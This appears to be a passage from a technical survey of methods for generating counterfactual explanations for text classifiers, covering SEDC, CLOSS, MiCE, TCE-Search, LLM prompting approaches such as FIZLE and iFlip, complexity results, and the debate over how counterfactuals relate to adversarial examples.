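Let x be the original text, f the classifier, y′ the label that the person is asking about, and d a measure of the distance between two texts. The task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give this as the classic definition. They also describe a variant by Wachter and colleagues, which drops the condition and minimises a sum instead:

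loss(f(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′)

The loss is large when the classifier is far from giving x′ the label y′, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of change. For text, d is often the word-level Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It can also be the distance between the two texts' sentence embeddings.

When there are more than two labels, the words to change depend on the target label y′. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", to which the answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" explains why the answer is not "on the bed", and changing "clean" to "dirty" explains why it is not "in the laundry hamper".

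The formula requires a flip and favors sparse changes, but it doesn't cover plausibility. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) therefore adds the requirement that x′ be the same kind of text as x, such as a film review. It also requires a firm flip, meaning that the probability of y′ exceeds a threshold τ.

These demands conflict even in the film sentence. Changing "superb" to "splendid" gives "negative" a probability of only 0.52, and also changing "film" to "sequel" raises it to 0.80. Neither edit counts if τ is 0.9. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" reaches 0.91 on its own, but if "dreadful" isn't in the candidate set, a firmer flip requires changing more words. Plausibility can also require more changes. Replacing "excellent" with "dreadful" in "an excellent cast" leaves "an dreadful cast", so the article has to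 change too.

### Removing words

Martens and Provost's method, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), has the least freedom because it can only delete words. It starts by deleting each word on its own, as TextFooler does to rank words. If no deletion flips the label, SEDC takes the word whose deletion moved the score furthest towards a flip and tries deleting each of the other words along with it. It continues by *best-first search*, which means that at every step it extends the most promising set of words found so far, even if it has to return to an earlier one.

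With the weights used earlier, "A long superb film with an excellent cast" scores 2.7. SEDC would first submit eight texts, each with one word missing. Deleting "superb" lowers the score most, to 1.1. SEDC would then submit seven texts, each missing "superb" and one other word. Deleting "excellent" as well lowers the score to −0.4, so the explanation is the pair "superb" and "excellent".

The search isn't really necessary for a linear classifier. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that it's enough to multiply each word's weight by its feature value, sort the words by the product, and delete words starting with the largest. Deleting a word lowers the score by exactly its product, so this order gives the smallest possible set of words.

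The remaining text is "A long film with an cast", which is ungrammatical. Gilo and Markovitch object that such explanations differ from the usual counterfactuals, which are complete examples of the other class.

### Swapping words with CLOSS

*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) introduced CLOSS, a method that replaces words without changing the number of tokens. CLOSS needs white-box access to a classifier built on a pretrained language model such as BERT. It first collects candidate substitutions, then estimates how useful each one is in combination with others, and then assembles the edit.

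To collect candidates, CLOSS sets the words aside and treats the text's embeddings e₀, …, eₙ₋₁ as numbers that it can change freely. It looks for new embeddings E′ that minimise

CE(M(E′), y′) + Σⱼ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

Here M(E′) is the classifier's output for the altered embeddings, and CE is the cross-entropy loss against the target label y′. The second term adds up how far the embeddings have moved. It is a sparsity penalty that grows at the same rate from the first small step onward, so moving an embedding is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty. This favours solutions in which most embeddings stay close to where they started.

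The altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any word. CLOSS turns them back into words with a *language-model head*, the final layer that a model like BERT uses to guess a hidden word. After each of 30 optimisation steps, CLOSS passes the current embeddings through the classifier's layers and then through this head, which rates every word in the vocabulary at every position. CLOSS then adds to each position's candidate set the highest-rated word that isn't already there, which gives 30 candidates per position by the end. Training the model to classify has changed the layers beneath the head, so the original head no longer fits them. Pope and Fern retrain it on the 1,000 texts they want to explain.

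CLOSS then estimates what each substitution adds when others accompany it. It borrows the *Shapley value* from game theory, which measures how much a player contributes on average to the coalitions that the player could join. The players here are substitutions, and a coalition L is a set of them made at the same time. Its value V(L) is how far it moves the classifier's score towards the target label. The estimate for a substitution s is

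SV(s) = average V(L) over coalitions with s − average V(L) over coalitions without s

CLOSS uses coalitions of only one size, half the number of changes it may make, whereas a full Shapley value would cover coalitions of every size.

The benefit is clearest in the earlier case where deletion ranking failed, a network that labels "a superb and brilliant cast" positive as long as one word of praise remains. Suppose the candidates are "superb" → "weak", "brilliant" → "dull" and "cast" → "crew", and each coalition contains two substitutions. Only the pair "weak" and "dull" flips the label, so it has value 1 and the other two pairs have value 0. "Weak" then gets (1 + 0)/2 − 0 = 0.5, as does "dull", while "crew" gets 0 − 1 = −1. The two useful substitutions rank highest, although neither has any effect alone.

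Trying every coalition would take too long, so CLOSS samples them. It first uses gradients to choose the positions that matter most, up to the limit on changes. For a text of 80 tokens and a limit of 15%, it chooses 12 positions, which have 360 possible substitutions, and tests these in coalitions of six. Testing each substitution five times on average requires 1,800 appearances, or 300 tests with six substitutions each. Longer texts have more substitutions, but their coalitions are proportionally larger, so the number of tests stays the same.

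The last stage is a beam search that keeps 15 edited texts. It extends each one with the substitutions that have the highest Shapley values, then ranks the results by the target label's score minus the fraction of tokens changed. The search stops as soon as an edited text changes the classifier's prediction.

Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on 1,000 IMDb reviews of at most 100 words and on QNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. To see what each part contributes, they also ran three reduced versions. The results for BERT were these:

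| Version | IMDb: label not flipped | IMDb: tokens changed | IMDb: perplexity | QNLI: label not flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLOSS | 4.1% | 2.8% | 98.9 | 3.5% |
| Without Shapley values | 11.6% | 5.1% | 116 | 6.4% |
| Without optimised embeddings | 8.4% | 3.2% | 94.9 | 6.1% |
| Without retraining the head | 7.5% | 2.9% | 102 | 5.7% |

The reviews averaged 57 words, so the full version typically changed about two. The Shapley values matter most. Without them, CLOSS ranks substitutions only by the importance of their position. It then fails almost three times as often on the reviews and changes nearly twice as many tokens. A wider beam did not compensate for their absence, even when it used more queries.

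The effect of the optimised embeddings is harder to isolate, because the version without them takes its candidates from the original pretrained model and so also loses the retrained head. The version that keeps the optimisation but not the retrained head fails almost as often, and for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, it failed more often on QNLI (7.9% against 7.2%). The optimisation seems to help mainly when the head can decode the optimised embeddings. It also makes the text less natural, since perplexity is lowest without it. When Pope and Fern raised the limit on changed tokens from 10% to 50%, CLOSS likewise failed less often but perplexity rose.

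Many of the flipped reviews had one or two new sentiment words, while the rest of the text still supported the old label. In some reviews, CLOSS turned a phrase of praise or blame into a non-word. Pope and Fern suggest that this may compensate for CLOSS being unable to delete words.

### Blanking out and refilling

MiCE can replace a stretch of text with one of a different length. Ross and colleagues use a second model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text. The editor is a version of T5, a language model trained partly on that task, and they train it further for each classifier in advance. They blank out 20% to 55% of the tokens in texts from the classifier's training data, choosing the tokens where the gradient of the label's score is largest. They then put the label in front of each text and train the editor to restore the missing words, so it learns which words go with each label, such as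 "positive" or "negative".

To explain a decision, MiCE blanks out the most important tokens of the new text and puts the target label in front. The editor then writes 15 versions. If any of them flips the label, MiCE tries again with fewer tokens blanked out, and otherwise with more. This is a *binary search* over the share of tokens to blank out. The range starts at 0% to 55% and halves with each try, and MiCE stops after four tries. It keeps the three best texts and repeats the search until the label flips, for at most three rounds in total.

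MiCE changed a RoBERTa classifier's prediction on all 5,000 IMDb reviews tested, with an average word-level distance of 17.3% of the review's length. On a topic task with six labels, it changed the prediction for 99.2% of texts, with a distance of 26.1%. In both cases, the edited texts were about as predictable to a language model as the originals. However, that language model was a T5, like the one that wrote the edits, so the edited texts may have been more predictable to it than they would be to a different model.

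The label in front of the text is essential for keeping edits small. When neither stage used it, MiCE still flipped 99.4% of the reviews, but only by rewriting more of the text, which raised the distance to 36.9%. Blanking out random tokens instead of important ones raised the distance from 17.3% to 25.7%.

Even at its best, MiCE changes more than 30 words in an average review, far more than CLOSS does. The results are not directly comparable, because CLOSS was tested on shorter reviews and different classifiers, but the difference in method would also produce such a gap. CLOSS adds one substitution at a time and checks for a flip, whereas MiCE rewrites many words at once and never checks which of the new words were needed.

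### Any edit, any distance

An editor like MiCE's learns one way of changing texts, so a user who wants a different distance measure may have to retrain it. Gilo and Markovitch's TCE-Search instead takes the distance measure d as an input to a general search. It also needs no gradients, so it can explain classifiers such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

TCE-Search can delete, insert or replace a word in any text. A masked language model trained on texts of the target class supplies insertions and replacements. Other replacements come from banks of ten words that are significantly over-represented in that class, such as adjectives for sentiment or nouns for news topics. For sentiment, the program also tries antonyms from WordNet. A filter based on the language model GPT-2 discards any text whose loss is more than 1.5 times that of the original.

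The search always continues from the text t with the lowest value of

(1 − w) · d(x, t) + w · h(t)

where h(t) = max(0, (τ − P(y′ | t))/τ) measures how far t still is from a flip. In the first pass w = 1, so only progress towards the flip counts. Then w halves with each pass, and distance from the original counts for more. In the film sentence, with τ = 0.5, changing "superb" to "excellent" lowers h from 0.54 to 0.50. That is an improvement in the first pass. In the second pass, where w = 0.5, the total rises from 0.27 to 0.32, because one changed word in seven costs more than the small gain in probability is worth.

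TCE-Search starts with a fallback, the closest training text that the classifier already gives the target label. It keeps the best text found so far, so it can stop at any time and still return a text with the target label. Longer runs found closer texts on all eight datasets until the improvement levelled off.

Its edits are often very simple. It changed "dull" to "entertaining" in "This beautifully animated epic is never dull", and "best" to "worst" in "best punjabi food". The word banks helped significantly on every dataset, and removing them raised the average distance on AG's News from 0.23 to 0.34. The antonyms made no significant difference, perhaps because the word banks already supplied similar words.

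When both methods explained the same RoBERTa sentiment classifier, MiCE needed fewer word changes than TCE-Search on Yelp reviews (a distance of 0.27 against 0.56) and Amazon reviews (0.32 against 0.45). TCE-Search needed fewer on short film reviews (0.21 against 0.26), and it did better on all four datasets when d measured the distance between sentence embeddings or between grammatical structures. MiCE had no way to minimize those two distances directly, so the last result mostly confirms that a method does better on a measure when it searches for good scores on that measure.

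### Writing the whole text at once

A language model can also write the whole edited text at once. Polyjuice, by Wu and colleagues, is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. The user chooses a type of edit, and *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight, including negation, insertion, deletion and a change of quantifier. The user can also mark where the edit should go with a blank, as *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes.

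Polyjuice generates sentences without any information about the classifier. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that these sentences become explanations only after a filter picks the ones that change the classifier's prediction most. The survey expresses doubt that such a loose connection is enough. Polyjuice also needs examples of good edits for training, and *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that these do not exist for every task.

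Large language models need no such training. FIZLE, which Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, consists of prompts. The "naive" prompt gives the model a text and the classifier's label, and asks for minimal changes that would produce another label. The "guided" version has two steps: the model first lists the words that it thinks caused the label, and then changes as few of them as possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a DistilBERT classifier and measured similarity between sentence embeddings, where higher means closer:

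| Model and prompt | IMDb flip rate | IMDb similarity | AG's News flip rate | AG's News similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, guided | 97.2% | 0.89 | 82.4% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, naive | 99.6% | 0.87 | 84.4% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, guided | 93.6% | 0.85 | 62.5% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, naive | 99.6% | 0.72 | 90.1% | 0.41 |

With the naive prompt, GPT-4o flips more labels because it rewrites more of the text. On AG's News, its edited texts have little in common with the originals. Polyjuice is an extreme case, flipping 96.9% of the IMDb reviews but with a similarity to the originals of only 0.25. The IMDb reviews were a hard test for Polyjuice because it works on single sentences.

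FIZLE uses a language model to predict which words are important, and doesn't check the predictions against the classifier's gradients or the effect of deleting words. If the classifier depends on an odd word such as "sequel", a language model that interprets the review as a person would is unlikely to pick it. FIZLE is therefore likely to find edits that would change a reader's mind and to miss the classifier's quirks.

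### Feeding the result back

iFlip tells the writer whether the edit worked. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, have a language model write an edited text and submit it to the classifier. If the classifier gives the target label, iFlip returns the text. Otherwise the language model gets the original, the failed attempt and some feedback, and tries again, up to five times.

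The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its current label, a list of the words that an importance method ranks highest, or advice in plain language that the writing model composes for itself. A combined version uses all three kinds. Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with the naive FIZLE prompt and two other methods. CGG names the most important words in its prompt, and Causal What-Ifs revises its text repeatedly without feedback from the classifier. With Llama 3.3 70B as the writer and BERT as the classifier, the results were these:

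| Method | IMDb flip rate | IMDb similarity | AG's News flip rate | AG's News similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 88.7% | 0.87 | 52.6% | 0.69 |
| FIZLE | 92.4% | 0.87 | 41.6% | 0.71 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 0.79 | 63.6% | 0.46 |
| iFlip, plain-language advice | 99.6% | 0.90 | 90.0% | 0.53 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 100% | 0.90 | 97.5% | 0.46 |

Wang and colleagues report that, across all their tests, iFlip's flip rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of the earlier methods, and its similarity was 4.95% lower. The drop was larger on news topics, where the similarity of iFlip with plain-language advice was a quarter lower than FIZLE's. In a very small study, three people rated edits of ten news items and clearly preferred iFlip, giving it 5.1 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.9 for FIZLE.

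The feedback probably explains less of the improvement than you would expect from iFlip's design. On IMDb, the smallest writer, OLMo2-7B, needed only 0.13 extra rounds per review on average, so more than four-fifths of the reviews must have flipped at the first attempt, before any feedback. FIZLE flipped 58.5% with the same writer, so much of the gain over FIZLE must come from iFlip's opening prompt, which includes a hint about the task.

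On AG's News, where extra rounds were common, OLMo2-7B flipped 74.2% of the labels when it tried again without feedback. Giving it a list of words ranked by SHAP, an importance method based on Shapley values, raised this to 80.2%, but a list of random words raised it to 79.4%. Repeated attempts seem to matter more than accurate information about which words are important.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens if iFlip keeps revising after it has succeeded. The extra rounds undid many of the flips. With confidence feedback and OLMo2-7B, the flip rate fell from 96.4% to 67.7% on IMDb and from 78.4% to 50.7% on AG's News. On IMDb, the extra rounds also did not bring the texts closer to the originals, although the model was prompted to do this.

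In one example, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence described a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground. In the second round, the writer changed the second sentence to "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors", and the label became "contradiction", as intended. In the third round, the writer added that another man was making designs outside, and the label went back to "neutral". In another case, the label alternated from round to round although the printed text stayed the same. Either the versions differed in something invisible, such as spacing, or the classifier's output was unstable.

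Stopping at the first flip avoids these losses but rules out finding a smaller edit. TCE-Search avoids this trade-off because it keeps its best text while it looks for a better one. If iFlip also saved its best text, it could keep revising without risking these losses.

### Why the closest edit is hard to find

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the closest text with another label, except in simple cases such as SEDC with a linear classifier. Artelt and colleagues collected and extended the proofs that explain why. They start by asking whether any change of cost at most k produces the target label. An algorithm can answer this for linear classifiers and single decision trees in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

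For networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, the question is *NP-complete*. A proposed edit is easy to check, but an algorithm that always found one in polynomial time could be used to solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP. The question is also hard for ensembles, including those made of linear classifiers or decision trees. If the edited text must also be one that a ReLU network classifies as plausible, the question becomes NP-complete even for a single linear classifier.

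Even getting close to the best edit is hard for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs: ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models, which label an input by the most similar known examples. Artelt and colleagues prove this for the version of the problem that minimises loss plus λ times distance. If P ≠ NP, then for any polynomial p(n) in the model's size n, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one.

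The proofs build on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no values makes a logical formula true. Roughly, one can build a network that outputs 1 if its inputs satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't, then ask for a counterfactual with output 1. If the formula can be satisfied, the lowest squared loss is 0, and a small enough λ makes the rest of the objective tiny. If it can't, the squared loss is at least 1 for every input. Even a very poor approximation would reveal which case applies, and so would solve 3-SAT.

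Word substitution fits this setting fairly well, because each permitted swap is a yes-or-no choice. However, the models listed in the paper do not include transformers such as BERT. The results also concern the worst case, so they rule out a fast method that works for every network and input, but not one that does well on ordinary reviews. Artelt and colleagues conclude that it may be more reasonable to look for a counterfactual with useful properties than for the closest one, and they call for more study of average cases.

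For short texts, one can sometimes still prove that an edit changes as few words as possible. A one-word flip is always minimal, but proving that a two-word flip is minimal requires ruling out every single substitution. For a 57-word review with 30 candidates per word, that means checking 1,710 substitutions, which takes about as many queries as some attacks use. A three-word flip also requires ruling out 1.4 million pairs, and a four-word flip another 790 million triples. Even then, the proof covers only the words in the candidate sets.

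## Are adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations the same thing?

An attack program and an explanation program can minimise exactly the same quantity. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes it as

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y′)

Here d′ measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired label y′, and λ weights that penalty. Wachter and colleagues minimise the same kind of sum to find counterfactual explanations. The version given earlier puts λ on the distance instead, but balances the same two things. Researchers had been using equivalent formulas since 2014 to make image classifiers fail. Neither the searcher's purpose nor the true label appears in the sum, and most of the disagreement is about whether either belongs in the definitions.

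### Pixels, incomes and words

Wachter and colleagues cited DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, as an example of a counterfactual under another name, but they thought such attacks made poor explanations. Most attacks make tiny changes to a great many pixels, while a person can only take in a few changes. They therefore suggested a distance that adds up the changes to the separate variables, after dividing each by how much that variable typically varies in the data. Minimising this sum tends to leave most variables unchanged. They also suspected that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual should describe a *possible world*, the philosophers' term for a way things could have been, such as one in which an applicant has a higher income.

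Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. They cite Su and colleagues, who made networks mislabel most of their test images by changing one pixel in each. That is the sparsest change possible, but it explained nothing. Other researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled the classifier, so such images can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift conclude that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent and differ only in what the inputs mean to people. An applicant understands what an income is, but people learn little from the redness of one pixel. An image could have a useful counterfactual if researchers knew what the units inside the network stood for. For example, the explanation might be that the network would have labelled the image "car" instead of "building"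 if its hubcap unit had been more active.

Browne and Swift treat single letters, like pixels, as raw data with little meaning. Whole words are more like incomes, which have meaning. By their standard, replacing "film" with "sequel" explains the film classifier's label, even though the same edit makes the classifier mislabel the text. They similarly accept that a counterfactual is explanatory if it shows that a hiring decision depended on race or age, even if it only justifies ignoring the decision. Their account separates attacks on pixels from explanations about incomes, but gives no reason to separate attacks from explanations when both swap words.

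Many researchers instead distinguish the two by what people want from them. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review by Verma and colleagues, argues that the terms are not interchangeable. Attackers usually want to change an image without anyone noticing, and often want a confident mistake well beyond the decision boundary. Explainers want few changes, preferably ones that the person affected can act on. Freiesleben reports a related view from Grath and colleagues, who contrast explaining a decision by pointing out the change with flipping it while hiding the change. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) still separates the two by purpose. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) contrasts the imperceptible noise of attacks with the meaningful changes of explanations, at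 least for attacks on undefended image classifiers. That contrast is hard to apply to words, because anyone who compares the two texts can see which word is new.

### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben objects that a definition should not depend on anyone's intentions. An applicant may ask a bank for an explanation in order to deceive it, and an attacker may prefer realistic changes because they are harder to detect. Freiesleben also does not think that the two can be distinguished by whether the changed inputs are meaningful. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's program refuses a loan that it would have granted if the applicant had a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan, or if the applicant had claimed to own two more pets. Claiming more pets is still a trick, even though everyone understands what a pet is.

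The definitions assume a fixed classifier f, an input x and a distance d. The distance must be the same in both directions and zero only between identical inputs.

- x′ is an *alternative* to x if f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- x′ is an *ε-alternative* to x if it is an alternative and d(x′, x) < ε, for some chosen ε > 0.
- x′ is a *counterfactual* to x if d(x′, x) is minimal subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- x′ is *misclassified* if f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.
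- x′ is an *adversarial* to x if it is an ε-alternative to x and misclassified.

People become relevant only at a later step, when a counterfactual or an adversarial is presented. A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form that a person can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial.

Freiesleben uses an imaginary, perfect image classifier to argue that the two concepts differ. This classifier gives the true label to every input that has one. Given a picture of a 3, a search can still find a similar picture that the classifier calls a 9, and this is a counterfactual. But the new picture does show a 9, so the label is correct. Because the classifier never makes a mistake, it has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

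This argument is convincing only to someone who already agrees that an adversarial example must be misclassified. A researcher who defines an adversarial example as the closest input with a different label can answer that the perfect classifier has plenty of them, all harmless. Freiesleben's better argument is that nobody would use the word "adversarial" for an input that the classifier labels correctly, because it is no help in an attack. The perfect classifier isn't needed either. The film classifier is far from perfect, but it correctly labels "A long film with a dreadful cast" as negative, and one correctly labelled counterfactual is enough to show that the concepts differ.

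Browne and Swift are right that the same formula can be used to search for both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. But that doesn't make everything the search finds the same kind of thing, because the formula doesn't take true labels into account.

Freiesleben also explains why the search mostly finds mistakes in images and sensible counterfactuals in loan data. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images from different classes are far apart. A nearby image with a different label therefore probably lies in a region without training images, where the classifier's labels are unreliable. Loan data has fewer variables with simpler relations between them, and explainers often add constraints that keep the edited input close to real cases.

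As with images, there are far more possible sentences than any training set could cover. But two ordinary sentences with opposite true labels can differ by only one word, which is rarely true of two photographs. The smallest change that flips a classifier's prediction for a positive review may therefore be one where the new prediction is correct, such as substituting "dreadful", or one where it is a mistake, such as substituting "splendid", depending largely on how distance is measured.

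### Three flips and three distances

Three of the single-word edits to "A long film with a superb cast" flip the label from positive to negative. The table gives three measurements for each. The embedding distances are invented, but they reflect the difference between ordinary embeddings and ones tuned for synonyms, like TextFooler's.

| Edit | Words changed | Distance in a synonym embedding | Distance in an ordinary embedding | Misclassified? |
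|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb → dreadful | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | no |
| superb → splendid | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | yes |
| film → sequel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

If d is the number of changed words, all three edits are counterfactuals, since no edit can change fewer than one word. With ε = 2, all three are also ε-alternatives, but only "splendid" and "sequel" are adversarials. Replacing "superb" with "laughable" also produces a misclassified text, but the classifier's label stays positive, so the text is not an alternative and therefore not an adversarial. This definition excludes such missed changes, although Chen and colleagues count them as a second kind of adversarial example.

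Measuring distance in an embedding breaks the tie. In the synonym embedding, "splendid" is the only counterfactual, and it is also an adversarial example. The only counterfactual in the ordinary embedding is "dreadful", while "splendid" and "sequel" are still adversarial examples at ε = 1, so no edit is both. The classifier and the readers are the same in both cases, and only the distance differs.

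An attacker can also shrink the set of adversarials by lowering ε. In the synonym embedding, ε = 0.3 leaves only "splendid". Freiesleben describes adversarials as special cases of misclassified counterfactuals that may lie further from the original. Without this allowance for extra distance, "sequel" would stop being an attack as soon as someone found a closer flip.

### Must a counterfactual be the closest?

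Freiesleben requires maximal closeness because a longer edit can include changes that don't affect the outcome. Suppose a loan applicant learns that a set of changes, including a change of gender from female to male, would have secured the loan. If the other changes alone were enough, the explanation wrongly suggests that gender mattered. The greedy attack described earlier can also include unnecessary changes. It changed "superb" to "excellent" and "film" to "sequel", although the second change was enough. Someone who read this as an explanation might think that "excellent" had counted against the film.

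A weaker rule also prevents this by requiring that restoring any one of the changed words would undo the flip. Martens and Provost applied such a rule to deletions. If "slow" has a weight of −1.2 in the film classifier, "A slow film with a laughable cast" scores −0.2. Changing either "slow" back to "long" or "laughable" back to "superb" raises the score to at least 0.5, so both changes are needed for the flip. The edit still fails Freiesleben's test under word-count distance, because one-word flips exist. But it contains no idle change, so the argument about gender gives no reason to exclude it.

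Even the closest edit doesn't prove that the label needed the original word. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" suggests that the label depended on "superb", but changing "film" to "sequel" also flips the label while leaving "superb" in place. When several edits are equally close, someone has to choose which to show, and Freiesleben leaves open how many a person needs. Wachter and colleagues had already said that a varied set of counterfactuals is often more informative than just the closest one.

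The strict definition would also exclude much of what explanation programs produce, because they generally can't guarantee the closest edit for neural networks. Freiesleben puts less weight on closeness than on misclassification, and concedes that a close edit may still be a relevant explanation even if it isn't the closest. It seems better to treat closeness as a measure of an explanation's quality than as a requirement. Closeness is still a reason for caution when borrowing attack programs to produce explanations, because an attacker can stop at any close enough edit that changes the classifier's prediction.

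### Wrong originals and missing true labels

The definitions give odd results when the classifier is already wrong about the original text. "A long film with a laughable cast" scores 0.5, so the film classifier calls it positive, although readers would call it negative. Replacing "film" with "sequel" lowers the score to −0.8 and flips the label to negative, which is correct. The edited text is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, and an experiment that counted it as a successful attack would be counting a corrected mistake.

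Replacing "laughable" with "splendid" instead lowers the score to −0.1 and changes the classifier's label to negative, but the true label is now positive. The classifier was wrong before the edit and is still wrong after it. By Freiesleben's definition, the edited text is an adversarial example, even though the edit reversed the meaning. When there are only two labels and the classifier mislabels the original text, an edit that flips the classifier's label makes it correct if the true label stays the same and wrong if the true label changes. The reverse holds when the classifier labels the original correctly. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by defining adversarial examples only for texts that the classifier labels correctly. There is no reason to restrict counterfactual explanations in this way, because wrong decisions are often the ones that most need explaining.

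Some edited texts have no true label. According to Freiesleben, this may be because experts disagree about the input or because it is too unrealistic to judge. Deleting "superb" leaves "A long film with a cast", which the film classifier scores at −0.4 and labels negative. Most readers would say it expresses no opinion. The edited text is an alternative and, if one deletion counts as one change, a counterfactual. It cannot be an adversarial example, because it has no true label for the classifier to get wrong. Many of the ungrammatical texts that attack programs produce may also lack a true label, although a program that only checks the classifier's label will count them as successes.

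Mistakes are harder to identify when readers only partly agree on a label. If seven in ten readers call an edited review favourable and the classifier labels it negative, the definition doesn't determine whether the classifier is wrong. The researcher has to decide how much agreement makes a label true, and that decision affects how many adversarial examples are counted.

Freiesleben admits that true labels are expensive to collect and sometimes unknown, and proposes a possible substitute based on causes. Under this test, an adversarial example would be a small change to something causally irrelevant that still alters the prediction. The extra pets fit this well, since buying a fish does not make anyone more likely to repay a loan. "Sequel" also fits if being a sequel has no bearing on whether this reviewer liked the film. But the test requires at least part of a causal model of the task,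 and Freiesleben notes that such models are extremely difficult to obtain.

### How close are the two kinds of output?

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, left the definitions aside and compared what the methods return. They took Wachter and colleagues' method and two attacks developed for images, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner, and worked out their solutions for a classifier with a linear score f(x) = w · x + b. If s is the target score, Wachter and colleagues' method changes the input by

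δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is now the weight on distance. DeepFool changes it by

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

Both methods move the input straight towards the boundary. If the target score is the boundary itself, so that s = 0, they differ only in the λ, and subtracting one formula from the other gives a gap of length

|f(x)| · λ / (‖w‖ · (‖w‖² + λ))

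The gap is small when the input starts near the boundary, and it vanishes as λ approaches 0. Pawelczyk and colleagues say the match is exact at a certain positive value of λ, but in their own formula only λ = 0 closes the gap. Carlini and Wagner's attack also moves along w, by a multiple c that the attacker sets, so it matches DeepFool if c = −f(x)/‖w‖². For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on the distance between the outputs, which also shrink as the original score approaches the target.

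Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared an explanation method, C-CHVAE, with an attack called NAE. Both search the codes of a generative model, which are short lists of numbers that the model turns into realistic inputs. If both methods use the same generative model and C-CHVAE can change every feature, they have the same objective. Their outputs can then differ by at most L · (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the two searches moved from the original code, and L is an upper bound on how fast the generated input changes as the code changes.

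The tests used tables of personal data:

- Adult, with 48,842 people, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year
- COMPAS, with 10,000 defendants and a decision about bail
- German Credit, with 1,000 credit applications.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also used a synthetic dataset of 5,000 points. They tested logistic regression models and neural networks, and no result exceeded its bound. To see whether attacks and explanations changed the same features, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and correlated the rankings, with 1 meaning identical order. On COMPAS and Adult, the average correlation was 0.88 to 0.97 between Wachter and colleagues' method and the two gradient-based attacks, and 0.90 to 1.00 between the two methods that used generative models. It fell to between 0.57 and 0.86 when one method used gradients and the other a generative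 model. Whether a method used gradients or a generative model therefore predicted its output better than whether it was designed for attack or explanation.

To keep the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues let the explanation methods change every feature, including ones like age that a real applicant can't change at will, which made agreement more likely. The measures also don't use true labels, so they can't show how many of the outputs were adversarials in Freiesleben's sense.

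Very little of the mathematics carries over directly to words. Suppose the features of the film classifier are counts of the nine weighted words that have appeared in its examples, including "slow". DeepFool's formula would remove 0.15 of a "superb", add 0.18 of a "dreadful", and set the count of "excellent" to −0.14, which no real text could match. In a neural network, the same calculation on embeddings produces a vector between those of real words, and a program must then choose a real word nearby. Two methods with nearly identical outputs before this step may choose different words, and one word may preserve the true label while the other reverses it.

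The bound for generative models has a similar problem, because it assumes that a small change in the code causes only a small change in the output. Text changes in whole words, so a generator that maps a continuous range of codes to texts without any jumps must produce the same text for all of them. The claim about shared objectives doesn't depend on this assumption. If an attacker and an explainer choose from the same candidate sets with the same distance, constraints and goal, they are solving the same problem, so the same edits are best for both.

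### Reasons and the flips that break them

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, prove a connection that does hold for words, but for a different kind of explanation. They define an *explanation* of a label as a set of feature values, none of which can be dropped, that guarantees the label whatever the other features are. A *counterexample* is a set of the same kind that guarantees some other label. Two sets *break* each other if they give different values to at least one feature.

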